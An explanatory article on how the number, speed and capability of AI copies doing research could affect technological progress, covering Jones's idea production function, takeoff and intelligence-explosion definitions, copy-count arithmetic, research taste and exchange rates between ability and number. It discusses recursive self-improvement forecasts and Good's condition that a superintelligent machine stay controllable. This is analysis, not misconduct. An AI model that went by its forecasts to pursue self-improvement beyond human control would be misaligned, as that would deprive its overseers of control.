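# How the number and ability of advanced AI systems affect the pace of technological progress

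## What the question is and how technological progress is modelled

The pace of technological progress depends on how much research people do and on how productive that research is. Advanced AI systems could change both. A scientist takes decades to train and cannot be copied, but a company that has trained an AI model can run as many copies of it as its chips allow. If those copies can do research, the question is how much the pace of progress depends on whether there are a thousand of them or a million, and on whether each one only matches the best people in its field or far exceeds them.

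The effect of advanced AI systems on the pace of technological progress depends on four quantities that are easily confused. Number is how many copies of an AI model run at once, with each running copy counted as one AI worker. Speed is how fast each copy works compared with a person. The capability gap is how far an AI system outperforms human researchers at the same work, leaving speed and number aside. Breadth of use is how many firms, laboratories and fields use the systems. A million copies as able as an average chemist, one copy that thinks a thousand times faster than a chemist, and one copy with insight that no chemist has ever had would contribute to a laboratory in very different ways, even if some method of accounting gave them the same total.

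A larger human population has more workers and is also more likely to include a genius. In *Growth and Ideas* (2004), the economist Charles Jones quotes William Petty, who argued in 1682 that one ingenious and curious man is more likely to be found among four million people than among four hundred. Copies of a single AI model all start with the same abilities, so running more of them adds workers without raising the chance of a genius in the same way. This is one reason to treat the capability gap separately from the number of AI systems.

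### The idea production function

Economists treat new ideas as a product, with a production function that relates the output of ideas to what goes into finding them. The version that Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, apply to AI goes back to Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*. Leaving out a constant, it reads:

new ideas per year = L^λ × A^(1−β)

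L is the number of researchers and A is the stock of ideas, or the level of technology. The whole stock matters because one person's use of an idea doesn't limit anyone else's. For example, ten factories can use the same chip design as easily as one can.

The exponent λ (lambda) is an elasticity. It measures the percentage increase in the output of ideas when the number of researchers rises by 1 per cent and other inputs stay the same. If λ is 0.5, then 1 per cent more researchers produce about 0.5 per cent more ideas a year, and four times as many researchers produce twice as many ideas. Going from a thousand researchers to a million multiplies the output of ideas by about 32, compared with a thousand if λ were 1. Jones gives duplication as the reason to expect a value below 1, since two teams that make the same discovery add only one idea to the stock.

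β (beta) measures how fast ideas get harder to find. It is the net result of two opposing effects. Earlier discoveries make today's researchers more productive, which Jones calls standing on shoulders. But researchers also tend to find the obvious ideas first, and he compares the remainder to a pond with ever fewer fish in it. (He writes φ for the quantity 1−β.) If β is zero, a fixed number of researchers improves technology by the same percentage every year, for ever. If β lies between zero and one, each researcher finds more ideas a year as knowledge grows, yet the percentage improvement shrinks. With β above one, even the count of new ideas per researcher falls.

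Dividing the equation by A gives the growth rate of technology, which is L^λ ÷ A^β. This rate is constant only if L^λ grows as fast as A^β. So in the long run, technology grows at λ/β times the growth rate of the research workforce. If λ is 0.5, β is 1 and the workforce grows by 2 per cent a year, technology grows by 1 per cent a year.

Growth models of the early 1990s, including Paul Romer's, in effect set β to zero. They implied that a larger research workforce brings permanently faster growth, and that a steadily growing workforce makes growth accelerate. Jones argued in 1995 that the record of the industrialised economies contradicts this, and he changed the model to fit that record. Evidence from individual industries supports his argument. Cunningham and colleagues cite research showing that steady progress has required ever more research effort in industries from agriculture to semiconductors.

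The change matters a lot for AI because a single large increase in the number of AI researchers would greatly raise the level of technology but leave its long-run growth rate the same. If the research workforce suddenly became a hundred times larger and then stayed at that size, growth under the illustrative values above would jump from 1 per cent a year to 10 per cent. By the time technology had doubled, growth would have fallen to 5 per cent, and after 90 years, with technology at ten times its old level, growth would be back to 1 per cent. To keep growth high, the workforce has to go on expanding or improving. AI research might achieve this, because it can produce better AI researchers.

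### The same equation inside AI research

In models of AI research, A stands for algorithmic efficiency, the inverse of the computing power needed to train an AI system to a given level of capability. If new methods reach last year's level with a third of the computing power, A has tripled. One simple measure is how much training it takes to predict text as well as GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. Cunningham and colleagues estimate a 700-fold improvement on that measure from 2019 to 2026.

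Effective compute is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. If a company doubles its training compute and its methods become three times as efficient, its effective compute increases sixfold. The measure puts hardware and algorithms on a single scale, but it assumes that better methods help equally at every size of training run. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that better methods help more in the largest runs.

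Effective compute describes what goes into a model. To measure what the model can do, Cunningham and colleagues use the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score that the research institute Epoch AI calculates from many benchmarks, the standard tests of AI performance. Their estimate, based on Epoch's data, implies that the score rises by about 15 points for every tenfold increase in training compute. Claude Opus 4.8, a 2026 model from the AI company Anthropic, scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. On that estimate, a roughly twelvefold increase in effective compute would account for the difference. Cunningham and colleagues warn that capability is hard to measure and that the index has flaws.

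Adding AI changes the equation in two ways. Research effort, the combined input from people, AI copies and computing power, replaces L. Research effort is also partly determined within the model, whereas population growth in Jones's version comes from outside it. Better algorithms make AI more capable, which increases research effort and leads to still better algorithms. This software feedback loop needs no additional chips. Whether it speeds up or fades depends on whether the extra research effort outweighs the growing difficulty of finding the next improvement.

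### Takeoff and intelligence explosion

Takeoff is the transition from AI of roughly human ability to AI far beyond it. According to AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* describes a fast takeoff as lasting minutes to days, a moderate one months or years, and a slow one decades or centuries. By that standard, compressing years of progress into a few months is moderate, though many people would now call it fast.

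Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, proposed a test based on the world economy instead. He calls takeoff slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year, and fast if the one-year doubling comes first. "Slow" is relative here, since an economy that doubles in four years grows by about 19 per cent a year.

Anyone with output statistics can apply Christiano's test, but it measures AI's effects rather than its ability. *A "slow takeoff" might still look fast*, an online essay, describes how AI might account for a small part of the economy until it is almost good enough to transform the whole. Output would then jump, which would count as a fast takeoff on Christiano's test, even though the technology had improved gradually.

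The term "intelligence explosion" is even looser. GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* (2026) uses it for years of AI progress compressed into months or less. In *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) set no threshold and call any choice of one fairly arbitrary. Cunningham and colleagues use the phrase only for a mathematical event. They define it alongside several related terms, partly because writers have used "recursive self-improvement" for all of them.

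| Term | Meaning | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback loop | What a system produces today becomes an input to it tomorrow; arguably most technologies have such loops | Cunningham and colleagues |
| R&D automatability | AI can, on its own and at equal cost, make improvements at least equivalent to those of human researchers; firms may still employ people | Cunningham and colleagues |
| Self-sustaining acceleration | AI progress speeds up although outside inputs, such as human staff and training compute, do not grow | Cunningham and colleagues |
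| Intelligence explosion (strict) | AI capability goes to infinity in finite time | Cunningham and colleagues |
| Intelligence explosion (loose) | Years of AI progress happen in months or less | GovAI |

If the first doubling of capability takes a year and each later doubling takes half as long as the one before, then in the equation infinitely many doublings fit into two years. Any real system would run into a limit first.

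These definitions describe different events. As Davidson and colleagues note, an explosion in the loose sense could happen without continuing acceleration if AI replaced human researchers and progress became much faster, then stayed at the new pace. A self-sustaining acceleration could start with each year only slightly faster than the last. It could also end early. Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts", in which AI rapidly improves the parts of model training that suit it until the parts it cannot improve limit overall progress.

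### Good's argument and its modern form

The phrase "intelligence explosion" comes from *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) by the mathematician I. J. Good. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines than people can. Good wrote that there would then "unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'" and that human intelligence would fall far behind. He concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control", a condition that later writers often omit when they quote him. Good also thought it "more probable than not" that such a machine would appear within the twentieth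 century. Vernor Vinge quotes this passage in his essay *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993).

The weak point in Good's claim is the word "unquestionably". Even if a machine can design a better machine, the next design could take a long time or be only slightly better. Cunningham and colleagues argue that even if AI did all AI research, there might not be an explosion if ideas got harder to find quickly enough or if some scarce input interrupted the loop. Good also wrote about a single machine far more capable than any human. The current argument gives as much weight to the number of AI systems as to their ability, and its supporters can make it without assuming that AI researchers are better than good human ones. The argument has six premises.

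1. **AI systems can do expert research.** They can choose problems, design experiments and interpret results about as well as professionals, as well as carrying out tasks that a person has specified.
2. **Many copies can run at once.** According to GovAI, only thousands of people work on the most advanced AI today, and automating their work could add the equivalent of millions more.
3. **More and abler researchers speed up progress.** In Jones's equation, λ is not close to zero, and greater ability adds something that greater number does not.
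4. **The gains outpace the rising difficulty.** Each improvement in AI adds enough research effort to bring the next improvement sooner, although that one is harder to find.
5. **No other input holds research back.** Computing power for experiments, time for training runs, data and the remaining human work do not become so scarce that extra AI researchers sit idle.
6. **Faster AI research speeds up technology in general.** The resulting systems do for medicine, energy or manufacturing what they did for AI.

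The argument can fail in part, and the outcome depends on which part fails. If vast numbers of AI systems can do research but ideas get harder to find faster than AI improves, there is a large gain and then a return to slower growth, as in the earlier example of a burst. If chips run short, progress slows towards the pace at which factories can supply them. If everything holds except the spread to other fields, the result is what Cunningham and colleagues call a narrow acceleration, in which AI very quickly becomes very good at improving algorithms, and perhaps at mathematics and programming, while most of the economy changes much more slowly.

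*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, a paper from the research organisation Forethought, argues that AI able to do the work of human researchers would probably compress decades of scientific and technological development into years or months. *From AGI to Superintelligence*, a chapter of the essay series *Situational Awareness*, argues that AI systems vastly smarter than people would move from AI research to other fields, solve robotics, and set off an industrial explosion. Neither conclusion follows from rapid progress in AI alone, because drug trials and factory construction take time that better algorithms might not eliminate.

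In late 2026, AI systems already do a meaningful share of AI research under human direction. GovAI cites Anthropic's report that in August AI systems completed 26 per cent of its internal research and development with only high-level supervision, up from 1 per cent five months earlier. OpenAI reported in September that its systems routinely finish research tasks that would take its staff days. Both claims come from the companies themselves, and Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic helped write the GovAI paper.

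*When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, describes a disagreement about what such use amounts to. Some observers see the early stages of the feedback loop that Good described. Others see something closer to the arrival of spreadsheets or modern programming languages, which made people faster but left them in charge of the work. Cunningham and colleagues reach a conclusion between these two views. Based on a rough calculation, they conclude that the feedback loops are not yet strong enough for AI progress to accelerate without growing outside inputs, but appear to be getting stronger.

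## How many AI researchers could run at once, and how fast

The argument for a rapid takeoff assumes that many copies of an AI researcher can run at once. How many depends on how much computing power a company can spare for running them and how much each copy needs. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, give the relation as a formula:

copies = A × K ÷ c

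The number of copies that can run at once is K × A / c, where K is inference compute (the computing power used to run AI systems rather than train them), A is algorithmic efficiency, and c is the computing power one copy needs when A equals 1. Doubling either K or A therefore doubles the number of copies. Whitfill and Wu assume an AI system that can stand in for a human AI researcher in every respect, so they add the copies to the human staff. A company with 1,000 human researchers and 100,000 copies would have 101,000 workers.

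As written, the formula applies to a company that uses all its inference compute for research. For a company that also serves customers, Whitfill and Wu divide c by the share of inference compute that goes to research. If that share is a fifth, c is five times as large and the company can run a fifth as many research copies.

The formula also uses A, normally a measure of training efficiency, for the efficiency of running a system. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) treats both as doubling about every six months. This is roughly the midpoint between two estimates: training efficiency doubles every eight months, and the cost of running models halves about every four. The fall in cost partly reflects cheaper hardware and lower profit margins, so six months is a rough guess. If it's right, the same chips could run four times as many copies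 of an equally able system after one year, and about a thousand times as many after five.

In practice, companies use only some of their efficiency gains to run more copies of a model. They can also use them to make each copy faster or to build a larger, more able model. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo mostly made an existing level of performance cheaper and faster, whereas GPT-4 was a better model. Forethought observes that developers are generally much keener on releases that improve ability. A company that always uses its best model might therefore run no more copies next year than this year, although each copy would do better work.

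### Why costly training leads to many copies

Training a leading model takes far more computing power than running one copy of it, and once training ends, the same chips can run the model. A language model contains adjustable numbers, called parameters, and handles text in tokens, each about three-quarters of a word. As a rule of thumb, training takes about six calculations per parameter for each token of training text, while generating text takes about two per parameter for each token. So chips that spend 100 days training a model on trillions of tokens could in principle generate three times as many tokens over the next 100 days. One AI researcher would need only a tiny fraction of that output.

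The worked example below starts with a figure from Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), which considers an AI system that can automate AI research and takes 10²⁸ calculations (a 1 followed by 28 zeros) to train. The figure of ten words a second comes from Forethought's earlier paper, and the other assumptions are round numbers and engineering rules of thumb.

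| Quantity | Assumption | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Forethought's figure | 10²⁸ calculations |
| Computing power of the chips (K) | Training lasts 100 days | 1.2 × 10²¹ calculations a second |
| Number of chips | Each sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ calculations a second, about 40 per cent of the peak rate of Nvidia's H100 chip | 2.9 million |
| Size of the model | 20 tokens of training text per parameter | 9 trillion parameters |
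| Cost per token | Two calculations per parameter | 1.8 × 10¹³ calculations |
| Cost of one copy (c) | Ten words, or 13 tokens, a second | 2.4 × 10¹⁴ calculations a second |
| Number of copies | A equals 1, and every chip runs research copies | about 5 million |

The result depends heavily on the assumptions. Chips often work less efficiently when generating text than when training a model, because they spend much of their time fetching data from memory. At a tenth of the training efficiency, the same chips would run about half a million copies. If the company also used four-fifths of the chips for other purposes, it could still run about 100,000 copies, many times the research staff of any AI company.

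Larger training runs allow more copies, even though each copy needs more computing power. Suppose a company increases its training compute a hundredfold by making the model ten times as large and using ten times as much training text. If training still takes 100 days, the company needs 100 times as many chips. Each copy needs only ten times as much computing power to run, so those chips can run ten times as many copies. A smaller training run of 10²⁶ calculations gives about half a million copies on the same assumptions.

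These results are close to what Forethought estimated in March 2025. It estimated that the computing power needed to train a leading model at that time could probably run hundreds of thousands of copies, each producing about ten words a second, and that the number of copies would reach many millions within a few years. It concluded that by the time AI can do all AI software research, the copies would probably match the output of millions of top human researchers. By its estimate, perhaps hundreds of thousands of people worldwide do some form of AI software research, and most of them don't work on the most advanced systems. Situational Awareness had made a bolder forecast, that AI researchers would outnumber the few hundred researchers and engineers at a leading company by more than 100,000 to one, which would mean tens of millions of AI researchers.

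All of these estimates describe what chips could do if a company devoted them to running copies. A company that used all of its training chips to run AI researchers would have none left to train the next model.

### A smaller starting workforce

Forethought's paper of August 2025 starts from a much smaller number. It defines full automation of AI research as when a company can replace each human researcher with 30 equally able AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person. This multiplies research labour by 900. The paper describes the resulting workforce as 30,000 expert-level AIs working at 30 times human speed, equivalent to 900,000 experts at ordinary speed.

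Forethought chose these numbers to define "full automation" and didn't derive them from a count of chips. Without them, the phrase could describe a company that replaces each researcher with one slightly better AI system, or with a million far better ones. The two would have very different effects on progress.

A rough comparison suggests that a company with the chips in the worked example could run the starting workforce on a small share of them. If people think at about the pace of speech, or 2.5 words a second, then 30,000 copies at 30 times that speed produce 2.25 million words a second. The 5 million copies in the example produce about 50 million, so the starting workforce would need about a twentieth of the chips. Alternatively, the company could use all of its chips and let each AI researcher use about twenty times as many words as a person on the same problem. These figures are approximate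 because words are a crude measure of thought and running copies faster makes chips less efficient.

### Speed and continuous work

AI systems can do more work in a week than people, partly because they think faster and partly because they don't stop. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel (2026) estimates that current systems are about ten times as fast as a person, and that automated researchers, working through nights and weekends, would each do roughly 50 times as much in a calendar week as a human researcher. A week has 168 hours, 4.2 times a 40-hour working week, so a tenfold speed gives a factor of 42. A factor of 50 would mean that a person does about 34 hours of real work a week, which seems reasonable.

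The tenfold speed helps only on work that an AI system can complete. A system that follows a mistaken idea for a day wastes the equivalent of several weeks of human effort, although a person can discover the mistake the next morning. Running day and night could also raise Forethought's starting figure. If "30 times human speed" describes the pace during working hours, the equivalent of 900,000 people would become about 3.8 million.

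A chip usually runs several copies of a model at once, and a company has to run fewer copies to make each one faster. A copy that thinks ten times as fast uses at least ten times as much computing power, so the company can run at most a tenth as many. Better technology can increase both speed and number. Forethought cites an estimate by Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, that a million-fold increase in effective compute might allow 1,000 times as many copies, each thinking four times as fast and significantly more capable. A starting workforce of 30,000 AI researchers at 30 times human speed would then grow to 30 million at 120 times human speed. Number and speed together rise only 4,000-fold because much of the gain goes into ability.

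A company might choose speed over number because one researcher at 30 times human speed can finish some projects sooner than 30 researchers at ordinary speed. For example, a project might take one person 30 days, with half the work in a chain of steps that each depend on the previous one, such as tracing a fault through a computer program, and the other half easy to divide. Thirty people would need 15 days for the chain and half a day for the rest, while one researcher at 30 times human speed would finish everything in a day. The fast researcher also has no colleagues to brief and can't accidentally repeat their work.

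Adding researchers and speeding them up also have different effects in Jones's equation. If λ is 0.5, 30 times as many researchers produce about 5.5 times as many ideas a year, because they duplicate some of each other's work. If instead every researcher works 30 times faster, and everything else they depend on speeds up to match, they do 30 years of research in a year and produce 30 times as many ideas. Thirty copies for each original researcher, all working at 30 times the speed, would then produce about 164 times as many ideas. Treating them as 900 ordinary-speed researchers for each original one would give only 30 times as many.

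That calculation overstates the benefit of speed, because other parts of research don't accelerate when the researcher does. If an experiment takes a week on the available chips, a faster researcher can work on something else in the meantime but can't get the result sooner.

Even people who study the question closely can only guess how much AI progress would speed up if staff worked faster, and their guesses differ widely. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, an essay from an AI safety organisation about one of Anthropic's models, guesses that AI progress would double if staff worked about five times as fast. Anthropic had estimated that doubling overall progress would take a productivity gain roughly ten times as large as the one it observed. If a fourfold gain in productivity means working four times as fast, Anthropic's threshold is about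 40 times human speed, or eight times the essay's figure. The essay is very sceptical of Anthropic's estimate and expects that much speed to do far more than double progress.

### Longer thinking and competition for chips

The worked example assumes that a copy producing ten words a second does as much as a human researcher. That could be far too optimistic for the first systems able to do the job. Many recent models reason at length before answering, and can do much better when they use more computing power for it. Forethought considers the possibility that AI systems will at first need thousands of seconds to match one second of a human expert's thinking. In that case, 10 million copies would do only as much as a few thousand experts.

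Forethought expects this cost to fall and AI to provide far more research labour than people do soon after full automation. How soon depends on how quickly efficiency improves. At Forethought's pace of one doubling every six months, a thousandfold reduction in cost would take about ten doublings, or five years. It would take less time if AI had already sped up AI research, but a workforce equal to a few thousand experts might not speed it up much at first.

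The cost of a task that AI can already do may fall while the cost of the hardest task it can manage rises. An informal analysis that Forethought cites found that, for language models of equal performance, the amount of text a dollar buys has doubled about every 3.6 months since November 2021. But a company may spend the savings on running its best model for longer on harder problems, which would raise the cost per task at the frontier. In 2026 the philosopher Toby Ord and Epoch AI disagreed about whether rising inference cost per task will hold AI back.

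AI's gains in capability haven't come from it becoming less affordable, according to an article by Anders Cairns Woodruff on the reading list for the 80,000 Hours podcast episode *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* If he is right, the record so far gives little reason to expect that each gain in ability will mean fewer AI researchers can run at once. The record doesn't settle what the first fully automated researcher will cost, since that system would have to do harder and longer work than its predecessors.

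The same list includes an Epoch finding that global AI computing capacity is also growing, doubling every seven months, or increasing by a factor of about 3.3 a year. Efficiency that doubles every six months contributes another factor of four, so a company with a constant share of the world's chips could run about 13 times as many copies of an equally able system each year. If research tasks also needed 13 times as much thinking each year, the extra copies would not increase the amount of work completed.

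A company's AI researchers also compete with its customers for computing power. Patel has argued elsewhere that as models become smarter, the same computing power will earn more, so its price will rise. If one H100 chip could run a software engineer of human ability, he calculates, it should rent for over $250,000 a year at current market rates for engineers, about 15 times the spot price when he wrote. Every internal copy would then cost the company whatever a customer would have paid for the chip. The company would still run AI researchers if it expected their discoveries to be worth more, but it would have a strong reason to limit their number.

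Training and experiments also need chips. Whitfill and Wu cite a report that OpenAI spent three times as much on training in 2024 as on computing power for research. A larger AI workforce also tends to generate more ideas that need testing, so using chips to run AI researchers may leave too few for their experiments.

### The workforces that companies report

AI companies already run large numbers of agents, AI systems that carry out tasks over many steps. *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, a February 2026 essay, forecast that within a year or two the effective workforce of each leading American AI company would grow from a few thousand to tens of thousands, and then hundreds of thousands. According to the essay, OpenAI envisioned having hundreds of thousands of automated research "interns" by about November 2026.

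By August, Anthropic had around 30,000 agents doing research and engineering on its most-used internal platform at any given time, according to a company disclosure reported in Raj's *AI is now building AI*. Forethought's starting workforce happens to be the same size, but it consists of experts who need no human help and think 30 times as fast as people. Anthropic says that Claude doesn't yet operate fully autonomously in any area of research that it measured. Several agents may also be splitting a task that one person would do alone.

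Raj reports that Anthropic analysed more than a billion agent decisions from August. If the 30,000 agents made all of those decisions and no others that month, each made one roughly every 80 seconds. This rate is a poor measure of how much useful research they completed, because an agent can make many decisions while repeating a failed approach.

Patel cites OpenAI's finding that the heaviest 10 per cent of AI users among its researchers went from using about $1,000 of internal coding agents a day at the start of the summer to over $7,000 a day by the end of August. At $7,000 a day, one researcher's agents would cost more than $2.5 million a year. OpenAI evidently thinks this work is worth a large amount of computing power that customers also want.

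In July 2026 OpenAI also reported a hundredfold rise in the share of its research compute that it uses to run models for internal coding. The share must have started at 1 per cent or less, because it can't exceed 100 per cent. Raising the share lets a company run many more copies without buying chips or improving its algorithms. But once coding agents use more than 1 per cent of research compute, another hundredfold increase in their compute has to come partly from an increase in total research compute.

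## How far AI outperforms human researchers, and how ability trades against number

A company that runs 100,000 copies of an AI model gets little from them if each copy is a poor researcher. The value of the copies depends on the capability gap, which is their lead over human researchers at the same work. The gap is negative if the copies do worse. Observing it directly would require giving an AI system and a person the same problem and experiments, allowing for the system's greater speed, and comparing the results.

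Comparing the ability of AI systems with their number requires a scale for ability and an exchange rate, which is the number of extra copies worth as much as a given increase in ability. Forecasters have proposed several scales and exchange rates, mostly based on weak evidence.

### Scales for ability

The most familiar scale of ability is a person's position among others in the same profession. Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?*, a speculative essay on how AI systems might improve after they match top human researchers, measures this position partly by rank. Moving from the 1,000th best software engineer to the 100th best is a tenfold improvement. The essay extends the scale past first place by using a hypothetical set of many Earths, each with its own engineers. A tenfold improvement on the best engineer on one Earth would make a system the best engineer across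 ten Earths.

The other version uses standard deviations, a measure of spread, and assumes that ability within a profession follows a bell curve. For a profession of 2 million people, the two versions correspond roughly as follows.

| Standard deviations above the median | Rank among 2 million people |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000,000th |
| 1 | 300,000th |
| 2 | 50,000th |
| 3 | 2,700th |
| 4 | 63rd |
| 5 | Best across two Earths |
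| 6 | Best across 500 Earths |
| 7 | Best across 400,000 Earths |

Each further standard deviation is a bigger jump in rank than the last. Going from three to four improves a person's rank about 43-fold, and going from six to seven improves it 800-fold. So AI would pull away from people much faster if it gained standard deviations at a steady rate than if it gained rank at a steady rate. Redwood Research thinks rank may be the better measure near the top of the human range, and standard deviations above it. It gives the example of the board game Go, and believes the best program that developers could now build would easily beat the best player from a billion Earths.

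Neither version applies far above the human range. Redwood Research guesses that human variation ends at seven to nine standard deviations above the median, because brains have physical limits. A system at eleven standard deviations would have no human equivalent, however large the population.

Other forecasters measure AI's lead in multiples of the gap between a median researcher and a top one. The AI Futures Project, which published the *AI 2027* scenario, defines a "superintelligent AI researcher" in its *AI Futures Model* (2025) as a system that exceeds the best researcher at an AI company by twice the gap between that person and the company's median researcher. It defines artificial superintelligence by the same multiple, but applies it to virtually all cognitive tasks and measures the gap between the best humans and the median professional. Forethought uses a multiple of about three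 to describe the AI researchers that might exist after a million-fold gain in effective compute.

The size of this unit depends on which people one measures. Redwood Research suggests, as an illustration, that the median employee of an AI company might be 1.5 standard deviations above the median of the wider field, and the best few employees 4.5. The gap between the median and the best would then be three standard deviations within the company, but it is about five across the whole field of 2 million people. A lead of "twice the gap" could therefore mean six standard deviations or about ten.

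The ECI avoids this problem because it compares AI models with one another, so it doesn't depend on how people vary. It works well for showing that one model is ahead of another, but a model's score doesn't show where a good human researcher would fall on the same scale. The benchmarks behind it also mostly set the problem in advance, so two models with the same score could differ a lot in how well they choose what to work on.

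### Research taste

The AI Futures Project gives most weight to research taste, which is the skill of setting research directions, selecting experiments and learning from their results. In its model, research effort equals taste multiplied by the rate at which a company completes experiments, so doubling taste makes each experiment worth twice as much.

When chips limit how many experiments a company can run, better taste therefore helps more than additional researchers. Suppose a company has enough chips for 100 large experiments a month, and five of them usually lead to an improvement. Ten times as many researchers might propose ten times as many experiments, but the company could still run only 100. If better taste raised the number of successes from five to ten, the company would progress twice as fast with the same chips. For this reason, AI Futures Project expects better taste, more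 than better automated programming, to drive any takeoff that relies on software alone.

According to Forethought, the group's earlier work on *AI 2027* forecast that AI able to match the best human programmers would speed up progress fivefold, and that AI able to match the best human researchers would speed it up 417-fold. Both forecasts rest on judgement, and the difference between them comes largely from taste, the ability to decide what to try.

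The *AI Futures Model* assumes that a researcher at the 99.9th percentile has 3.7 times the taste of a median researcher. AI systems gain taste as effective compute grows, and they replace the people whose taste they exceed. The company's overall taste is the average taste of the researchers who remain. This average probably gives the best researchers too little weight, since a good research director can improve the choices of hundreds of colleagues.

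Research taste may not simply grow with effective compute. Researchers acquire it by seeing how experiments turn out, and it becomes less reliable as their field moves on to unfamiliar problems. An AI system could learn a great deal of taste from existing textbooks and papers, but only once, and it may then need new experimental results to keep improving. If so, a shortage of chips for experiments would limit the system's ability as well as the usefulness of extra copies.

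### Superhuman at one task and weak at another

Each of these scales gives an AI system a single position, although its abilities may be very uneven. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a test in which the company gives Claude code that trains a small AI system and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing correctness checks. In May 2025 Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast on average, and in April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled human researcher would need four to eight hours to make it four times as fast.

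The model far outperforms human researchers on this task. But Anthropic also reports that Claude remains much weaker than people at choosing goals, in both engineering and research. The speed test doesn't measure that ability, because a person has already decided that the code should run faster and how to measure success. A system that can speed up code but can't choose goals well might spend a week on a program that nobody needs.

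In June 2026 Anthropic judged that its newest model was still "well below the capability level of our human engineers" on automated AI research and development. METR, which tests AI models, reached a consistent conclusion. Both results can be true because the first concerns one task and the second the whole job.

The evidence is mixed on whether AI is better at carrying out research than at having ideas. Cunningham and colleagues cite a study by Si and colleagues (2025) in which AI-generated ideas for AI research rated highly against human ones, though a highly rated idea can still fail when someone tries it. They also cite Trehan and Chopra (2026), who found weaknesses in both taste and execution when AI systems attempted research on their own.

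An AI system's ability varies across skills, so a single measure of it can mislead. When the system works with people, its strongest skills matter most because people can do the rest, but when it works alone, it is limited most by its weakest essential skill. A system could therefore be a very valuable assistant for years before it could do adequate research on its own.

### The formula N = K × C^γ

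Cunningham and colleagues put ability and number into one formula:

N = K × C^γ

The effective number of AI researchers, N, depends on the inference compute a company devotes to research (K), the capability of its AI (C), and how much ability matters relative to number (γ, or gamma). If γ is zero, only more compute increases N. If γ is one, doubling C increases N as much as doubling K does.

The formula requires a numerical measure of capability, C. Cunningham and colleagues set C equal to e^ECI, so each additional ECI point multiplies C by e, or about 2.72. The choice of units is a convention, and with different units γ would change to compensate. A one-point lead therefore doesn't mean that a model is 2.72 times as good at research.

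In these units, existing estimates imply that γ is between 0.15 and 0.3. For a model that scores 15 points higher, the calculation is:

- If γ is 0.15, N increases by a factor of e^(15 × 0.15) = e^2.25, or about 9.
- If γ is 0.3, N increases by a factor of e^(15 × 0.3) = e^4.5, or about 90.

One copy of the better model is therefore worth about 9 to 90 copies of the weaker one, if both cost the same to run. If the better model costs three times as much per copy, a company that switches to it gains the equivalent of only 3 to 30 times as many copies. Progress also increases by less than N does. In Jones's equation with λ at 0.5, 9 to 90 times as many researchers would produce about 3 to 9.5 times as many ideas a year.

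Fifteen ECI points correspond to roughly a tenfold increase in training compute, or to algorithms that are ten times as efficient. A company that found such algorithms could train a better model, or it might use less compute to run each copy of a model as able as its old one, and so run perhaps ten times as many copies. At the bottom of the range for γ, the company would gain about equally from either choice. At higher values, the better model would be worth more, which fits the preference AI companies have shown for improving their models.

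The estimate of γ is weak. Cunningham and colleagues obtain it by combining two studies that used different tasks and generations of models, and they acknowledge that it is out of date. One study, Villalobos and Atkinson's *Trading Off Compute in Training and Inference* (2023), examines how far extra computing power at the time of use can make up for less training. The other relates training compute to ECI scores. Neither measures research output, and giving a system more computing power for a task is different from adding researchers to a project.

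By the formula, the 16-point lead of Claude Opus 4.8 over Claude 3.7 Sonnet makes one copy of Opus 4.8 worth between 11 and 120 copies of Sonnet. According to Anthropic, Sonnet could reliably complete software tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, while Claude Opus 4.6, a predecessor of Opus 4.8, could manage 12-hour tasks. Enough copies of Sonnet might complete a 12-hour task that divides neatly into short pieces, but even 120 copies could fail at one that doesn't. The right value of γ must therefore vary from task to task, and for some tasks no finite number of weaker copies would be enough.

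### Other exchange rates

Forethought estimates how many times a company would have to double its number of AI copies to match the benefit of doubling the effective compute used to train the model. Small machine-learning experiments suggest about 1.7 doublings, and studies of human productivity suggest about 2.5. Forethought gives more weight to the experiments and settles on 2. On that estimate, doubling effective training compute is as useful as running four times as many copies.

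The following table applies the estimates to a tenfold gain in effective compute that a company uses entirely to make its model more capable.

| Estimate | Number of weaker copies equal to one better copy |
|---|---|
| Cunningham and colleagues, γ = 0.15 | about 9 |
| Cunningham and colleagues, γ = 0.3 | about 90 |
| Forethought, machine-learning experiments | about 50 |
| Forethought, human productivity studies | about 320 |
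| Forethought, value used in its model | about 100 |

The highest estimate is more than 30 times the lowest. Because each estimate compounds, the difference would be more than a thousandfold after a hundredfold gain in effective compute.

### Greenblatt's split

A company can divide its gains in effective compute among the number, speed and ability of its AI systems, as Ryan Greenblatt does in the estimate used in the previous section. In the version that Redwood Research prefers, every tenfold gain brings three times as many copies, each thinking 1.25 times as fast and 1.2 standard deviations more capable. A million-fold gain, which is six tenfold gains, therefore brings about 700 times as many copies (Greenblatt rounds this to 1,000), each thinking about 4 times as fast and 7.2 standard deviations more capable.

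Greenblatt starts from 20,000 copies working at 50 times human speed, each about as good as the tenth-best human AI researcher. After the million-fold gain, there are 20 million copies working at 200 times human speed. The systems start slightly below the best human and end up about six standard deviations above the top of the human range. They would then be further above the best person than that person is above a median professional.

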